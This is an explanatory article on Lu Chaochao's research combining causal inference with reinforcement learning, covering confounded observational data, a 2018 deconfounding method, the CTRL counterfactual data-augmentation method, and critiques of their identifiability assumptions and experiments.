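# Lu Chaochao's work on causal and counterfactual reinforcement learning

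## How confounded data mislead a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. Causal inference is a set of methods for distinguishing an action's effect on an outcome from mere correlation. The two fields developed with "virtually no interaction between them", according to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026). Since 2018, the machine-learning researcher Lu Chaochao has written and co-written papers that combine the two, mostly for cases where experiments are dangerous or data are scarce.

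Lu finished his doctorate at the University of Cambridge in 2022. His joint supervisors were Zoubin Ghahramani and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato at Cambridge, and Bernhard Schölkopf and Michael Hirsch at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. SCAI's *Chaochao LU* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as Lead of Safe AI at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. He was first author of the earliest paper, a 2018 study with Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato on learning from records that omit something important. He and Biwei Huang shared first authorship of the 2020 paper that introduced CTRL, a method for generating data on actions nobody took. Huang led two 2022 papers on which variables a policy should depend on (AdaRL and a paper on "action-sufficient" state representations). Yuewen Sun led ACAMDA (2024), which is also about generated data. Most of Lu's other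 recent papers concern language and vision models, according to *Chaochao Lu*, his entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp.

### Learning by trying and learning from records

At each step the agent observes a state $s$, such as a patient's vital signs, and takes an action $a$, such as a drug dose. It then receives a reward $r$, a number that is higher for better outcomes, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. If the process ends after one action, the problem is a contextual bandit, and this simple case is enough to show most of the problems that confounded data cause.

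In the textbook setting, an agent learns by taking an action, seeing what happens and adjusting. This is rarely acceptable in medicine, because it would mean trying untested treatment strategies on patients. Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato (2018) start from this problem in *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings*. Researchers had already applied reinforcement learning to mechanical ventilation, sepsis and schizophrenia, and much of the work in healthcare learned from historical records alone. Finance has a milder version of the problem, because testing a trading strategy with real trades takes time and money.

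Records of this kind are observational data, meaning states, actions and rewards that resulted from someone else's decisions. They are harder to learn from than experiments for two reasons. The familiar one is coverage, since the records may contain few or no cases of the best action. The other is that the doctor may well have chosen a treatment based on a factor that the agent cannot see and that also affects the outcome. When an agent experiments, it picks its own actions, so a factor it cannot see may affect the outcome but not the choice. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, in *Why is Causal Inference Important for Reinforcement Learning?*, give the example of a patient's age or sex, which may decide the treatment yet be missing from the learner's data.

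### Kidney stones

Doctors have two treatments for kidney stones, A and B. Patients who got B recovered more often overall, but A did better both among patients with small stones and among patients with large ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened because doctors tended to use A on large stones, which are harder to cure, and this lowered A's overall recovery rate. A learner that sees only treatments and recoveries will settle on B, the worse choice for either size of stone.

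Stone size is a confounder here, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome. It creates a spurious correlation between treatment B and recovery, an association that does not come from one causing the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that distinguishes association from causation. In this notation, $p(r \mid a)$ is the probability of recovery among patients observed to receive treatment $a$, and $p(r \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$ is the probability of recovery if someone intervened to give $a$ to every patient. Lu and colleagues define confounding as the discrepancy between these two quantities.

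To see where the discrepancy comes from, it helps to write both as averages over the confounder $u$, as Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) do in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*:

$$p(r \mid a) = \sum_u p(r \mid a, u)\, p(u \mid a)$$

$$p(r \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_u p(r \mid a, u)\, p(u)$$

The recovery rates inside the two sums are identical. Only the weights differ. In the upper line, the weight on large stones is their share among patients who got treatment $a$, and for treatment A that share is inflated. In the lower line it is their share among all patients. The lower line is the back-door adjustment: take the effect of the action in each subgroup of the confounder, then average with each subgroup weighted by its size in the whole population. (The name comes from the path that leads out of the action backwards, through the common cause,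 and on to the reward.)

A learning agent needs the lower line. Once the agent takes over from the doctors and chooses treatments from the recorded state alone, stone size no longer affects who gets which treatment, except through what the state reveals about it. The mix of stone sizes among patients given each treatment then changes, so the old recovery rates no longer reliably predict the new ones. If the state carries some information about the confounder, the weights become $p(u \mid s)$, and the mistake is to use $p(u \mid s, a)$ instead.

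There are two usual ways to find $p(r \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$. A randomized trial assigns treatment by coin flip, which stone size can't influence. The back-door formula uses data that has already been collected, but it only works for someone who already knows which variables cause which. Suppose the third variable were blood pressure a week after treatment instead of stone size. Treatment might act partly by lowering blood pressure, and then comparing patients within each blood-pressure group would remove part of the treatment's effect. The same table of numbers would then call for the opposite reading. Choosing between the two readings takes knowledge of medicine, because the table doesn't show which variables cause which.

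The formula also requires measurements of the confounder, which most records lack. When the confounder is unmeasured, $p(r \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$ is not identifiable without further assumptions, meaning that the data do not determine it uniquely. A common remedy is to use a proxy variable, a recorded variable that carries information about the confounder, but Lu and colleagues warn that this works only under strict mathematical assumptions that are hard to check in practice. Their 2018 method estimates the confounder with a latent-variable model, a statistical model that infers unobserved variables from observed ones.

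More records of the same sort don't help. Tennenholtz and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which a patient is either healthy (reward 0) or sick (reward −1) and the learner sees only a noisy reading of the patient's state. They use a standard estimator, importance sampling, which reweights recorded episodes according to how likely a new policy would have been to take the same actions. Even with infinite data, its estimate of the new policy's value is wrong, and the error grows with the number of steps. This is a particular problem for reinforcement learning, where treatment usually takes many steps. In the model in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the hidden variable can also affect the next state, along with the action and the reward, so a learner may misjudge both where an action leads and what reward it brings.

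### Features that only accompany reward

An agent can also learn spurious correlations from things it can observe. For example, a delivery robot trained only in buildings with green lift doors could learn to head for green doors, because the colour perfectly predicts success even though it doesn't contribute to it. This policy would earn full reward until the robot moved to a building with grey lift doors.

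Much of Lu's later work is about this problem. His doctoral thesis, *Learning Causal Representations for Generalization and Adaptation*, describes a basic challenge: learning policies that do not rely on spurious correlations and so carry over to new environments. A 2022 workshop paper by Lu, Hernández Lobato and Schoelkopf, *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Generalization in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, has the same aim. More recently, Wang (2026) argues in *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning* that learning from correlations can entangle every observed part of the state with the agent's actions, which increases the amount of data the agent needs and leaves its policy open to this sort of error.

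The robot's problem and the kidney-stone problem are both called spurious correlation, but they need different solutions. Experimenting solves the kidney-stone problem because a hidden factor doesn't influence an agent's own random choices. It doesn't help the robot, which can vary where it drives but not the colour of the doors. A confounded estimate is wrong even in the hospital that supplied the records, whereas the green-door policy works in the buildings where the robot learned it, so testing it there would not reveal the fault. AdaRL and the related papers address the robot's problem by working out which variables a policy needs.

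### Structural causal models

Back-door adjustment answers questions about what an action does on average. Questions about what would have happened to one particular patient take more machinery, and CTRL depends on it. The basic object is a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term:

$$Y_i = f_i(X_i, U_i)$$

Here $X_i$ stands for the direct causes of $Y_i$, and the noise term $U_i$ stands for everything the model leaves out. A probability distribution over the noise terms completes the model. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving all the other equations unchanged.

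Bareinboim and colleagues give a small example with a clinic. Let $U$ be a patient's age on a scale from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The doctors' equation assigns treatment 0 to patients with $U \ge 0.8$ and treatment 1 to everyone else. Under nature's equation, a patient recovers if $U < 0.4 - \Delta X$, where $X$ is the treatment and $\Delta$ is between 0 and 0.4. If we delete the doctors' equation and give everyone treatment 0, the recovery rate is 0.4. If we give everyone treatment 1 instead, it falls to $0.4 - \Delta$. But in the clinic's records, no patient given treatment 0 has ever recovered, because only the oldest patients get it and they don't recover on either treatment.

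Even if the clinic recorded each patient's age, the learner could not use the back-door formula to adjust for it. The formula requires the recovery rate of younger patients under treatment 0, which the records do not contain because no younger patient received that treatment. Adjustment works only if each action is taken at least sometimes in each subgroup.

### What would have happened to this patient

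A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in the same case had the action been different. Bareinboim and colleagues place counterfactuals at the top of a three-level hierarchy named after Pearl, above seeing (what can I infer from the records?) and doing (what happens if I act?). In their example, whether a car will avoid an accident if it brakes hard is a question about doing, but whether hard braking prevented the accident is a counterfactual question, because the car has already braked and avoided it.

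Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation*, follow Pearl's procedure for answering such questions, which has three steps:

1. Abduction: use what happened to work out the value of the noise term.
2. Action: replace the equation for the action with the alternative action.
3. Prediction: run the altered model with the same noise value.

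A symptom score might change from one day to the next by the additive rule $s' = s - 3a + u$, where $a$ is 1 for treatment and 0 for none, and the noise $u$ averages zero. If a patient starts at 8, gets the treatment and is at 7 the next day, the noise must have been $7 - 8 + 3 = 2$. With the same noise but no treatment, the patient would have been at $8 - 0 + 2 = 10$.

Untreated patients who start at 8 stay at 8 on average. This patient reached 10 because something made the day worse than the model predicted, and a counterfactual has to keep that factor the same. Lu and colleagues distinguish their approach from standard Monte Carlo simulation, which draws new noise on every run and so simulates random members of the population rather than the same patient.

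Carrying the noise over requires knowing how it enters the equations, and even perfect experiments may not reveal this. For example, half of patients might recover with a treatment and half without it. The treatment may do nothing, with a coin flip deciding whether each patient recovers. Or the coin flip may sort patients into two types, one that recovers only with the treatment and one that recovers only without it. A randomized trial of any size would give the same result under both models. But if a patient took the treatment and recovered, the first model implies that she would have recovered without it, while the second implies that she would not have.

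The disagreement does not affect the choice of the treatment with the best average result, since the averages are equal. It matters when someone fills in an individual patient's missing outcome and treats it as data, because that value is reliable only if the assumption used to recover the noise holds. If the noise is additive, as in the symptom score, and the rule is known, subtraction recovers the noise. CTRL relies on the broader condition that the next state always rises, or always falls, as the noise increases.

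## Learning a policy from records with a hidden confounder

Lu and colleagues proposed a two-stage method in 2018. The researcher first fits a model of how the records arose, with the hidden confounder as one of its variables, and then trains a policy on episodes simulated from that model.

### Fitting the model

The method assumes that the confounder $u$ stays the same throughout an episode. One of the paper's examples is socio-economic status, which may affect both the drugs a patient can get and the patient's health, and is unlikely to change during a course of treatment. A doctor's impression of how ill the patient looks on a given day would not satisfy this assumption. The confounder can have several components, so it may represent more than one factor.

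At each step the records contain an observation $x_t$, an action $a_t$ and a reward $r_{t+1}$. The model adds a hidden state $z_t$, of which $x_t$ is a noisy view, and connects the variables like this:

- $x_t$ depends on $z_t$ and $u$.
- $a_t$ depends on $z_t$ and $u$.
- $r_{t+1}$ depends on $z_t$, $a_t$ and $u$.
- $z_{t+1}$ depends on $z_t$ and $a_t$, but not on $u$.

The confounder can distort an action's apparent reward, but not its apparent effect on the next state. The model represents each dependence as a normal distribution whose mean and variance come from a neural network.

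Lu and colleagues fit the model as a variational autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder takes a complete record and gives a probability distribution $q$ over the hidden variables. The decoder takes values of the hidden variables and gives the probability of the record. Training adjusts both parts to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x,a,r \mid z,u)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z,u \mid x,a,r)\,\|\,p(z,u)\big)$$

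The first term is high when the decoder can reproduce the record from the encoder's estimates. The second is a penalty that grows as those estimates move away from the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data (for $u$, a standard normal distribution). The encoder uses the whole sequence to estimate $u$ because $u$ is the same at every step and each step provides some evidence about it.

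The fitted model then supplies the reward for each simulated action:

$$p(r \mid z, \mathrm{do}(a)) = \int p(r \mid z, a, u)\, p(u)\, du$$

This is the back-door formula with an estimated confounder in place of a measured one. The program approximates it by averaging over 200 sampled values of $u$. Replacing the usual $p(r \mid z, a)$ with this corrected reward is the only change Lu and colleagues make to the learning algorithm itself. They use an actor-critic method, in which one network (the critic) predicts future reward from each state and another (the actor) learns to favour actions that do better than predicted. Other reinforcement-learning algorithms could also use the corrected reward.

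### A worked example of the reversal

Lu and colleagues built their own test problems, because they lacked real-world benchmarks with known effects. The same set of probabilities underlies the confounding in Pendulum and CartPole, two of the three problems. They describe $u$ as wealth, treatment 1 as expensive and treatment 2 as cheap:

| Group | Share of patients | Share given treatment 1 | Better outcome with treatment 1 | Better outcome with treatment 2 |
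|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 80% | 24% | 93% | 87% |
| Rich | 20% | 77% | 73% | 69% |

The paper names no source for these rates. The pattern is the one in the kidney-stone case, where the better treatment goes mostly to the group that does worse on either treatment. (Here that group is the rich, which is odd as sociology but makes no difference to the arithmetic.)

Treatment 1 is better for both groups. But the rich make up 44.5% of the patients who receive it and only 7.0% of those who receive treatment 2, so the records give

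$$p(\text{better} \mid 1) = 0.555 \times 0.93 + 0.445 \times 0.73 = 0.841$$

$$p(\text{better} \mid 2) = 0.930 \times 0.87 + 0.070 \times 0.69 = 0.857$$

If everyone received the same treatment, the weights would be 80% and 20% in both cases:

$$p(\text{better} \mid \mathrm{do}(1)) = 0.8 \times 0.93 + 0.2 \times 0.73 = 0.890$$

$$p(\text{better} \mid \mathrm{do}(2)) = 0.8 \times 0.87 + 0.2 \times 0.69 = 0.834$$

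The better outcome adds about −1 to the reward and the worse one about −200. Estimating the average reward from the records without adjusting for the confounder therefore gives −32.6 for treatment 1 and −29.4 for treatment 2, but the true averages are −22.9 and −34.0.

The formula calls for drawing $u$ from $p(u)$, but Lu and colleagues add that, given observational data, they draw it from the encoder's distribution $q(u \mid x, a, r)$ instead. This changes the question from how an action would do across the population to how it would do for a patient with this particular record. Suppose the record shows one step, in which the patient got treatment 1 and had the worse outcome. The probability that the patient is rich rises from 20% to 76%, and the chance of a better outcome at the next step is about 78% with treatment 1 and 73% with treatment 2. Both questions are legitimate, but a policy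 that depends only on the current state can't use the full record, so the population average is the relevant one for training it. The question about a particular record isn't quite a counterfactual either, since the draw preserves the patient's $u$ but not the other noise in the outcome.

For the policy experiments, a note in the appendix gives a 50/50 prior on $u$, although the split in the data is 80/20. The mismatch doesn't change which treatment ranks first. Treatment 1 is better in both groups, so it ranks first under any weights that are the same for both treatments. With equal weights, the two treatments score 83% and 78%. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can separate the two groups, but not whether it estimates their sizes correctly. The sizes would matter if one treatment worked better for the poor and the other for the rich.

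### What the experiments found

Lu and colleagues used three test problems. Two are the standard control tasks Pendulum and CartPole, and the third uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In Pendulum, the agent applies a force to swing a rod upright. Strong forces count as treatment 1 and weak ones as treatment 2, and the confounded reward is added to the usual one. In the MNIST version, the actions rotate a digit by up to 45 degrees. The observations are small, noisy images. To imitate a passing illness, the researchers placed a white square in the corner of three consecutive images in each sequence. They trained on 140,000 sequences of five steps and kept 28,000 for testing.

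Lu and colleagues first compared the model with a version that had no $u$. The full model produced sharper images on Pendulum and MNIST. On MNIST, the version without $u$ sometimes predicted white squares at non-consecutive steps, which never happened in the training data. When they plotted 128 samples of $u$ from the encoder, the points formed two clear clusters on both MNIST and CartPole, although the prior was a single bell curve. This is decent evidence that the encoder had found the two groups.

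Lu and colleagues compared policies only on Pendulum. One policy learned from the full model with the corrected reward, another from the model without $u$, and a third directly from the recorded data. Over 100 test episodes of 200 steps, the corrected policy earned much more reward on average than the other two and was much more likely to choose treatment 1. Both uncorrected policies chose wrongly more than half the time, as expected from the reversed ranking. They show these results as plots, without a table of scores. Their description suggests that the test episodes, like the training episodes, came from the learned models, not the original simulator. If so, the share of correct choices is stronger evidence than the reward totals, because an error in a model would affect both the policy and its score.

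The data were also simpler than hospital records because the recorded actions depended only on $u$, not on the state, as if doctors chose treatments by a patient's wealth and ignored symptoms. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model of medical data would need to include the link from state to action. They used no medical data and left work with hospitals for the future.

### Can the records reveal the confounder?

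The correction depends on how well the fitted model captures the joint distribution of the confounder and the recorded variables. Lu and colleagues argue that the records determine this distribution, at least approximately. The key step in their argument comes from earlier work on treatments given once. *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (Louizos, Shalit and colleagues, 2017) introduced an autoencoder called CEVAE for cases where a hidden confounder affects the treatment, the outcome and a set of noisy proxies. Lu and colleagues divide their own model into pieces with this structure, some centred on $z_t$ and some on $u$, and write that the 2017 paper proved that the observed variables are enough to recover the joint distribution.

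The 2017 theorem by Louizos and colleagues shows that if we recover the joint distribution, then we recover the treatment effect. The proof applies the back-door formula, and the recovery of the joint distribution is an assumption they state just before the theorem, not something they prove. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) makes the same objection, calling identification "trivial" once one assumes that much. The division into pieces is also a problem, because the piece centred on $z_t$ doesn't match the 2017 setting. In that setting, the hidden variable is the only common cause of the proxies, treatment and outcome, but in this piece the confounder $u$ still affects all three.

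Lu and colleagues qualify this a few lines later, saying that variational autoencoders do not guarantee recovery of the true model and that different parameters might fit the same data equally well if the hidden values shift to compensate. They mention a result that would identify their model if the hidden variables were categorical, but prefer the autoencoder because it requires weaker assumptions about the confounder. Identification therefore remains an assumption, and the experiments are the main evidence for the method.

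Recovery is possible in some cases, and a linear example shows how. Suppose that all variables are normal and linearly related, and that the records contain two proxies, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose errors are independent. The effect of the action on the reward is then

$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,r)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2) - \mathrm{Cov}(x_2,r)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,a)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2) - \mathrm{Cov}(x_1,a)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_2,a)}$$

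With a single proxy, an analyst can't tell how much of its variation is error. With two, their covariance measures the variation that comes from the confounder, because the confounder is all they share. For example, let the action $a$ and the proxies $x_1$ and $x_2$ each equal the confounder $u$ plus separate noise, and let the reward $r$ equal $a - 4u$ plus noise, with $u$ and every noise term having variance 1. The true effect of the action is +1. A regression of reward on action gives −1, while the formula gives $(-2 + 3)/(2 - 1) = 1$.

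In *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation with Deep Latent Variable Models*, Rissanen and Marttinen (2021) derive this formula and then test whether CEVAE works under weaker assumptions. They test whether its estimates approach the right causal effect as the data grow, even if it doesn't find the true confounder. The estimates did so on linear, normal data. With a binary confounder and a normally distributed latent variable, they were reasonable but never converged on the right effect. A version with a binary latent variable could converge on it, but sometimes got stuck on a poor solution.

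Complex proxies caused a different failure. When Rissanen and Marttinen added near-copies of the proxies, the model learned to reproduce them but did not capture the confounder. Halving the weight on the proxies fixed this, but lowering it further made the estimates wrong again. With images as proxies, the estimates had not settled after 500 passes through the data. A weight of 0.05 on the images gave almost exactly the right answer, while 0.1 and 0.01 did not. With real records, the right answer is unknown, so it can't be used to choose the weight.

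These findings are directly relevant to the 2018 benchmark, which has a binary confounder and image observations. The main model uses a normal prior for $u$, although the policy experiments use a binary one. The two clusters suggest that the model separated the groups anyway. Learning a policy also requires only ranking the actions correctly, which is easier than estimating their exact effects. But neither point shows that the method would work on hospital records.

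### Other methods for confounded records

CTRL does not help with this problem because it assumes there is no hidden confounder. Other researchers have developed methods that avoid estimating the confounder, but these need different information or give a weaker result.

Wang, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data*, use records to speed up learning for an agent that can also experiment. Their confounder may differ at every step and may affect the next state as well as the reward. The records must include either enough of the confounder for a back-door adjustment or an intermediate variable that carries the action's whole effect, such as the dose a patient actually takes after a doctor prescribes one. In the second case, an analyst can use front-door adjustment, which combines estimates of how the prescription changes the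 dose and how the dose changes the outcome. They prove that informative records reduce the agent's regret, the reward it loses while learning compared with the best policy. The proof assumes a linear model, and the method is of little use to someone who can't experiment.

Zhu, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data*, also rely on an intermediate variable $m$, but they learn from records alone and allow nonlinear relationships. They multiply each record's contribution to training by

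$$w = \frac{\sum_{a'} p(s', r \mid m, a', s)\, p(a' \mid s)}{p(s', r \mid m, a, s)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the outcome if someone set $m$ from outside, and the denominator is its probability in the records, so outcomes that confounding made too rare count for more. A variant of the method resamples the records in proportion to $w$. Because the weights don't depend on the learning algorithm, they work with many existing algorithms. But the user must know the causal diagram and estimate the probabilities in $w$, which gets much harder as the number of variables grows.

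In one of their tests, a frightened or bored passenger controls a pendulum ride and makes bad choices that the environment happens to reward. A standard algorithm for learning from records scored −98.5 on its own, 180.1 with reweighting and 181.8 with resampling. When the passenger's moods led to bad choices more often, the standard score fell to −531.5, the reweighted score to 85.2 and the resampled score to 113.6. Reweighting improved the score in all 16 settings tabulated. Resampling improved it in 15 and lowered it from 119.2 to 117.1 in the other, although Zhu and colleagues say that both corrections improved it in all 16.

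If the records contain neither the confounder nor a suitable intermediate variable, a learner can still plan for the worst case. The algorithm in Li, Zhang and Bareinboim's *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this by computing a lower bound on each action's Q-value, the total future reward expected after taking it. When the recorded action matches the one under evaluation, the algorithm updates its estimate as usual. Otherwise, it uses the lowest possible reward and the worst next state. The method requires a known limit on rewards, a finite set of actions, and a hidden variable that is drawn afresh at each step.

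They tested it on 12 Atari games, hiding part of the screen from the learner but not from the expert player who supplied the data. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert 1, the new method averaged 1.04, and three standard learners averaged between 0.09 and 0.13. The new method beat the expert in seven games.

The bound can be very cautious, though, and it favours whatever the recorded decision-maker did most. In the wealth example, 34.6% of patients get treatment 1 and 84.1% of those do well, so the guaranteed success rate is only 29%. The guarantee for treatment 2 is 56%, so a worst-case learner would wrongly choose treatment 2. This tendency probably helped in the Atari games, where the recorded player was good, but it is a handicap when the goal is to correct a common mistake.

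### Was it the first?

In their 2018 paper, Lu and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to consider confounders in "full RL problems with observational data". The word "full" excludes bandits, where actions do not change later states. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl had studied confounding in bandits in 2015, and Sen and colleagues extended that work to contextual bandits in 2016. The 2018 paper cites both and points out the difference.

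*A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) supports the claim, calling the 2018 paper "the first endeavour" to combine confounders with full reinforcement learning. However, the survey also describes work by Zhang and colleagues, not cited in the 2018 paper, on multi-step decisions with unobserved confounders. The claim is therefore safest if limited to learning a multi-step policy from records alone.

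Other researchers have cited the paper less favourably. Wang and colleagues incorrectly describe it as combining records with live experiments, and note that its method's regret is unknown. Zhu and colleagues cite Rissanen and Marttinen's results to warn that the paper's model can't estimate the correct effect when the latent variable has the wrong form or the data are complex.

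## Generating counterfactual data when records are few

A hospital may have only a few days of data on each patient, with one treatment tried each day, and patients may respond differently to the same drug. CTRL, the method in Lu and colleagues' 2020 paper, learns the rules of the environment from such records and estimates what would have happened on each recorded day under other treatments. It then trains a policy on the recorded and estimated outcomes together, an approach called counterfactual data augmentation. Buesing and colleagues had already used counterfactuals to improve policies, but their implementation assumed that the true rules of the environment were available.

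### How CTRL works

The method models the environment with one equation:

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_{t+1})$$

Here $U_{t+1}$ is the noise term. Lu and colleagues don't choose a form for $f$ or for the noise distribution in advance. They learn both with a bidirectional conditional GAN, which consists of three neural networks:

- The generator takes a state, an action and some noise, and produces a next state.
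- The encoder works backwards from a real next state to estimates of the state, action and noise behind it.
- The discriminator looks at a complete set of these values and guesses whether it came from the generator or the encoder.

The generator and encoder learn to produce outputs that the discriminator cannot tell apart. They succeed fully only when their outputs have the same joint distribution, so that generated next states look like real ones and the encoder's noise values work as inputs to the generator. An extra penalty keeps the encoder's estimates of the state and action close to the recorded values.

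After training, the program estimates the noise in a recorded step, picks another action at random from the allowed range, and runs the generator with the recorded state, the new action and the same noise. These three operations are Pearl's abduction, action and prediction.

The last stage trains a Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, on the real and generated steps. Lu and colleagues use a variant that reduces the tendency of such networks to overestimate Q-values. It also splits each Q-value into the value of the state and the advantage of the action, because a patient who is about to go home has good prospects under almost any treatment. The model predicts only next states, so the reward for a generated step must come from a known reward function. *Counterfactual experience augmented off-policy reinforcement learning* (2025) describes an alternative that gives each generated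 outcome the reward of the most similar real outcome.

The personalised version adds a factor $\theta_C$ to the equation to represent differences in how patients respond. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, estimates this factor from a short window of the patient's states and actions. The program then sorts patients into groups with similar estimates, generates data for each group and trains a separate policy on it. A new patient gets the policy of the group that best matches the patient's history. All patients still contribute to learning $f$, which helps when each has only a few records.

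### Why the outcome keeps its rank

Many combinations of $f$ and noise distribution fit the same records, so it isn't obvious that the generated outcomes mean anything. Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper gives conditions under which all these combinations agree. The noise must be independent of the state and action, and $f$ must be strictly monotonic in the noise, meaning that the next state always rises, or always falls, as the noise increases. If it rises, the proof goes like this:

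1. Fix a state $s$ and an action $a$. More noise always gives a higher next state, so an outcome higher than 84% of the possible outcomes must come from a noise value higher than 84% of noise values.
2. An analyst can find that percentage from the records, without knowing $f$.
3. Changing the action to $a'$ leaves this step's noise value alone. Since noise is independent of the action, the value is still higher than 84% of noise values.
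4. The next state also rises with noise under $a'$, so the counterfactual outcome is higher than 84% of the outcomes under $a'$.

If $F_a$ is the cumulative distribution of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, the counterfactual outcome is

$$s'_{\text{cf}} = F_{a'}^{-1}\big(F_a(s')\big)$$

Neither $f$ nor the noise distribution appears in this formula.

For example, suppose that blood pressure under dose A is normally distributed with mean 60 and standard deviation 10, and that a patient on dose A has a reading of 70. That is one standard deviation above the mean, or about the 84th percentile. If readings under dose B have mean 80 and standard deviation 5, the same patient would have had a reading of 85, which is also one standard deviation above the mean. Adding the average difference of 20 to the patient's reading would give 90 because it ignores the smaller spread under dose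 B.

The proof also needs the outcome to move in the same direction with the noise for every action, which the theorem's wording doesn't guarantee when actions are discrete. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) gives an example in which the noise $U$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome with treatment is $U$. Without treatment, the outcome is $U - 1$ in one model and $-U$ in the other. The two models produce identical data, but for an untreated person with outcome −0.3, the first gives 0.7 with treatment and the second gives 0.3. In the blood-pressure example, a reversal of this kind would change the answer from 85 to 75. CTRL's network uses only positive weights, so its output always rises with the noise. This determines which answer the program gives, but there is no way to tell from the records whether that answer is right.

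Lu and colleagues say that the theorem also holds for discrete states, but it applies to few such cases. If a patient either recovers or doesn't, strict monotonicity allows the noise only two values, one for each outcome. Because the noise is independent of the action, the recovery rate would then have to be the same under every treatment.

The network also doesn't fully match the proof. Working out the noise requires the state, the action and the next state, but the encoder, as Lu and colleagues define it, receives only the next state. For example, a reading of 85 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for dose A but one above the mean for dose B, so the correct noise value depends on which dose the patient had.

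### CartPole

Lu and colleagues first tested CTRL on CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They replaced the usual two actions with eleven and added 5% noise to states and actions. They used random actions to generate training sets of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 trials, each 20 steps long, so the smallest set had only 1,000 steps.

Three of the comparison methods also generated extra data, but from simpler models: one with no noise, one with a normal distribution and one with a mixture of normal distributions. Three others were established algorithms. STEVE and PETS use learned models of the environment, and BCQ learns from fixed records. The last was the same Q-network trained on real data alone. None could experiment during training. Lu and colleagues plot the results of ten test runs per method. CTRL earned the most reward at every data size, and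 its lead was clearest on the small sets.

To test the personalised version, Lu and colleagues simulated 50 trials each under the gravity of Jupiter, Neptune, Earth, Mercury and Pluto. CTRL learned a separate policy for each group it found, and these policies did better than STEVE, PETS and BCQ under all five gravities. The comparison favours CTRL because the other methods had to use a single policy for all five. A fairer test would have given them the same groups. Lu and colleagues left out meta-learning methods, which are designed to adapt to new tasks, on the grounds that these typically don't learn from fixed records.

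### Sepsis records

The medical test used records of 15,656 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from the MIMIC-III database. Each patient's state had 46 variables, including laboratory results, vital signs and demographic details. The actions were doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, each on a scale from 0 to 4. The general version of CTRL had 120,000 training examples and the personalised one, which needs sequences, had 80,000.

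The general policy recommended more vasopressors and less fluid than the doctors had given. Its average estimated Q-value was higher than the doctors', and the personalised policies scored higher still. Lu and colleagues conclude that the policy "is able to increase survival time".

The Q-values don't support that conclusion, because they are the network's own estimates and the learned policy always chooses the action with the highest one. If the same network scores the doctors' choices, the learned policy will score at least as high as the doctors, however poor the estimates are. Suppose three doses each have a true value of 10, but the network estimates them at 9, 10 and 12. The policy picks the third and scores 12, while doctors who use all three equally average 10.3. The correction for overestimation reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Splitting patients into groups could make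 it worse, since each group has less data and so noisier estimates. Errors in the generated data could also distort the scores.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that without a real-world experiment, "we cannot verify the true effect of the learned ...". They suggest that the policy might guide doctors and further evaluation. Their experiment shows that CTRL can run on hospital data and produce a policy that differs from current practice, but it gives no evidence about survival.

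### Hidden causes and several kinds of noise

The sepsis records probably also break the theorem's first condition, that the noise is independent of the action. A doctor may give a higher dose because a patient looks frail, and frailty may affect the next day's blood pressure without being among the 46 variables, which makes it part of the noise. The readings recorded under the higher dose then come mostly from frail patients, so their 84th percentile doesn't match the 84th percentile among everyone else. The 2018 method was built to handle this kind of hidden confounding. The personal factor $\theta_C$ might capture a lasting trait such as frailty, but Lu and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

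In *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) extend the theory to some confounded cases. They study models in which each noise value gives a different outcome. They note that their first theorem is similar to CTRL's. A second allows a hidden confounder if the records include an instrumental variable, which is independent of the noise and affects the outcome only through the outcome's causes. The instrument must influence those causes strongly and take at least as many values as they do. A third theorem uses measured variables that account for all the dependence between the noise and the causes, as in back-door adjustment.

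The quantile argument also works only when the outcome is a single number. Outcomes with several dimensions have no natural order from lowest to highest, and Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues say it isn't clear how to generalise the monotonicity condition to them. Even CartPole has four state variables, with noise added to each.

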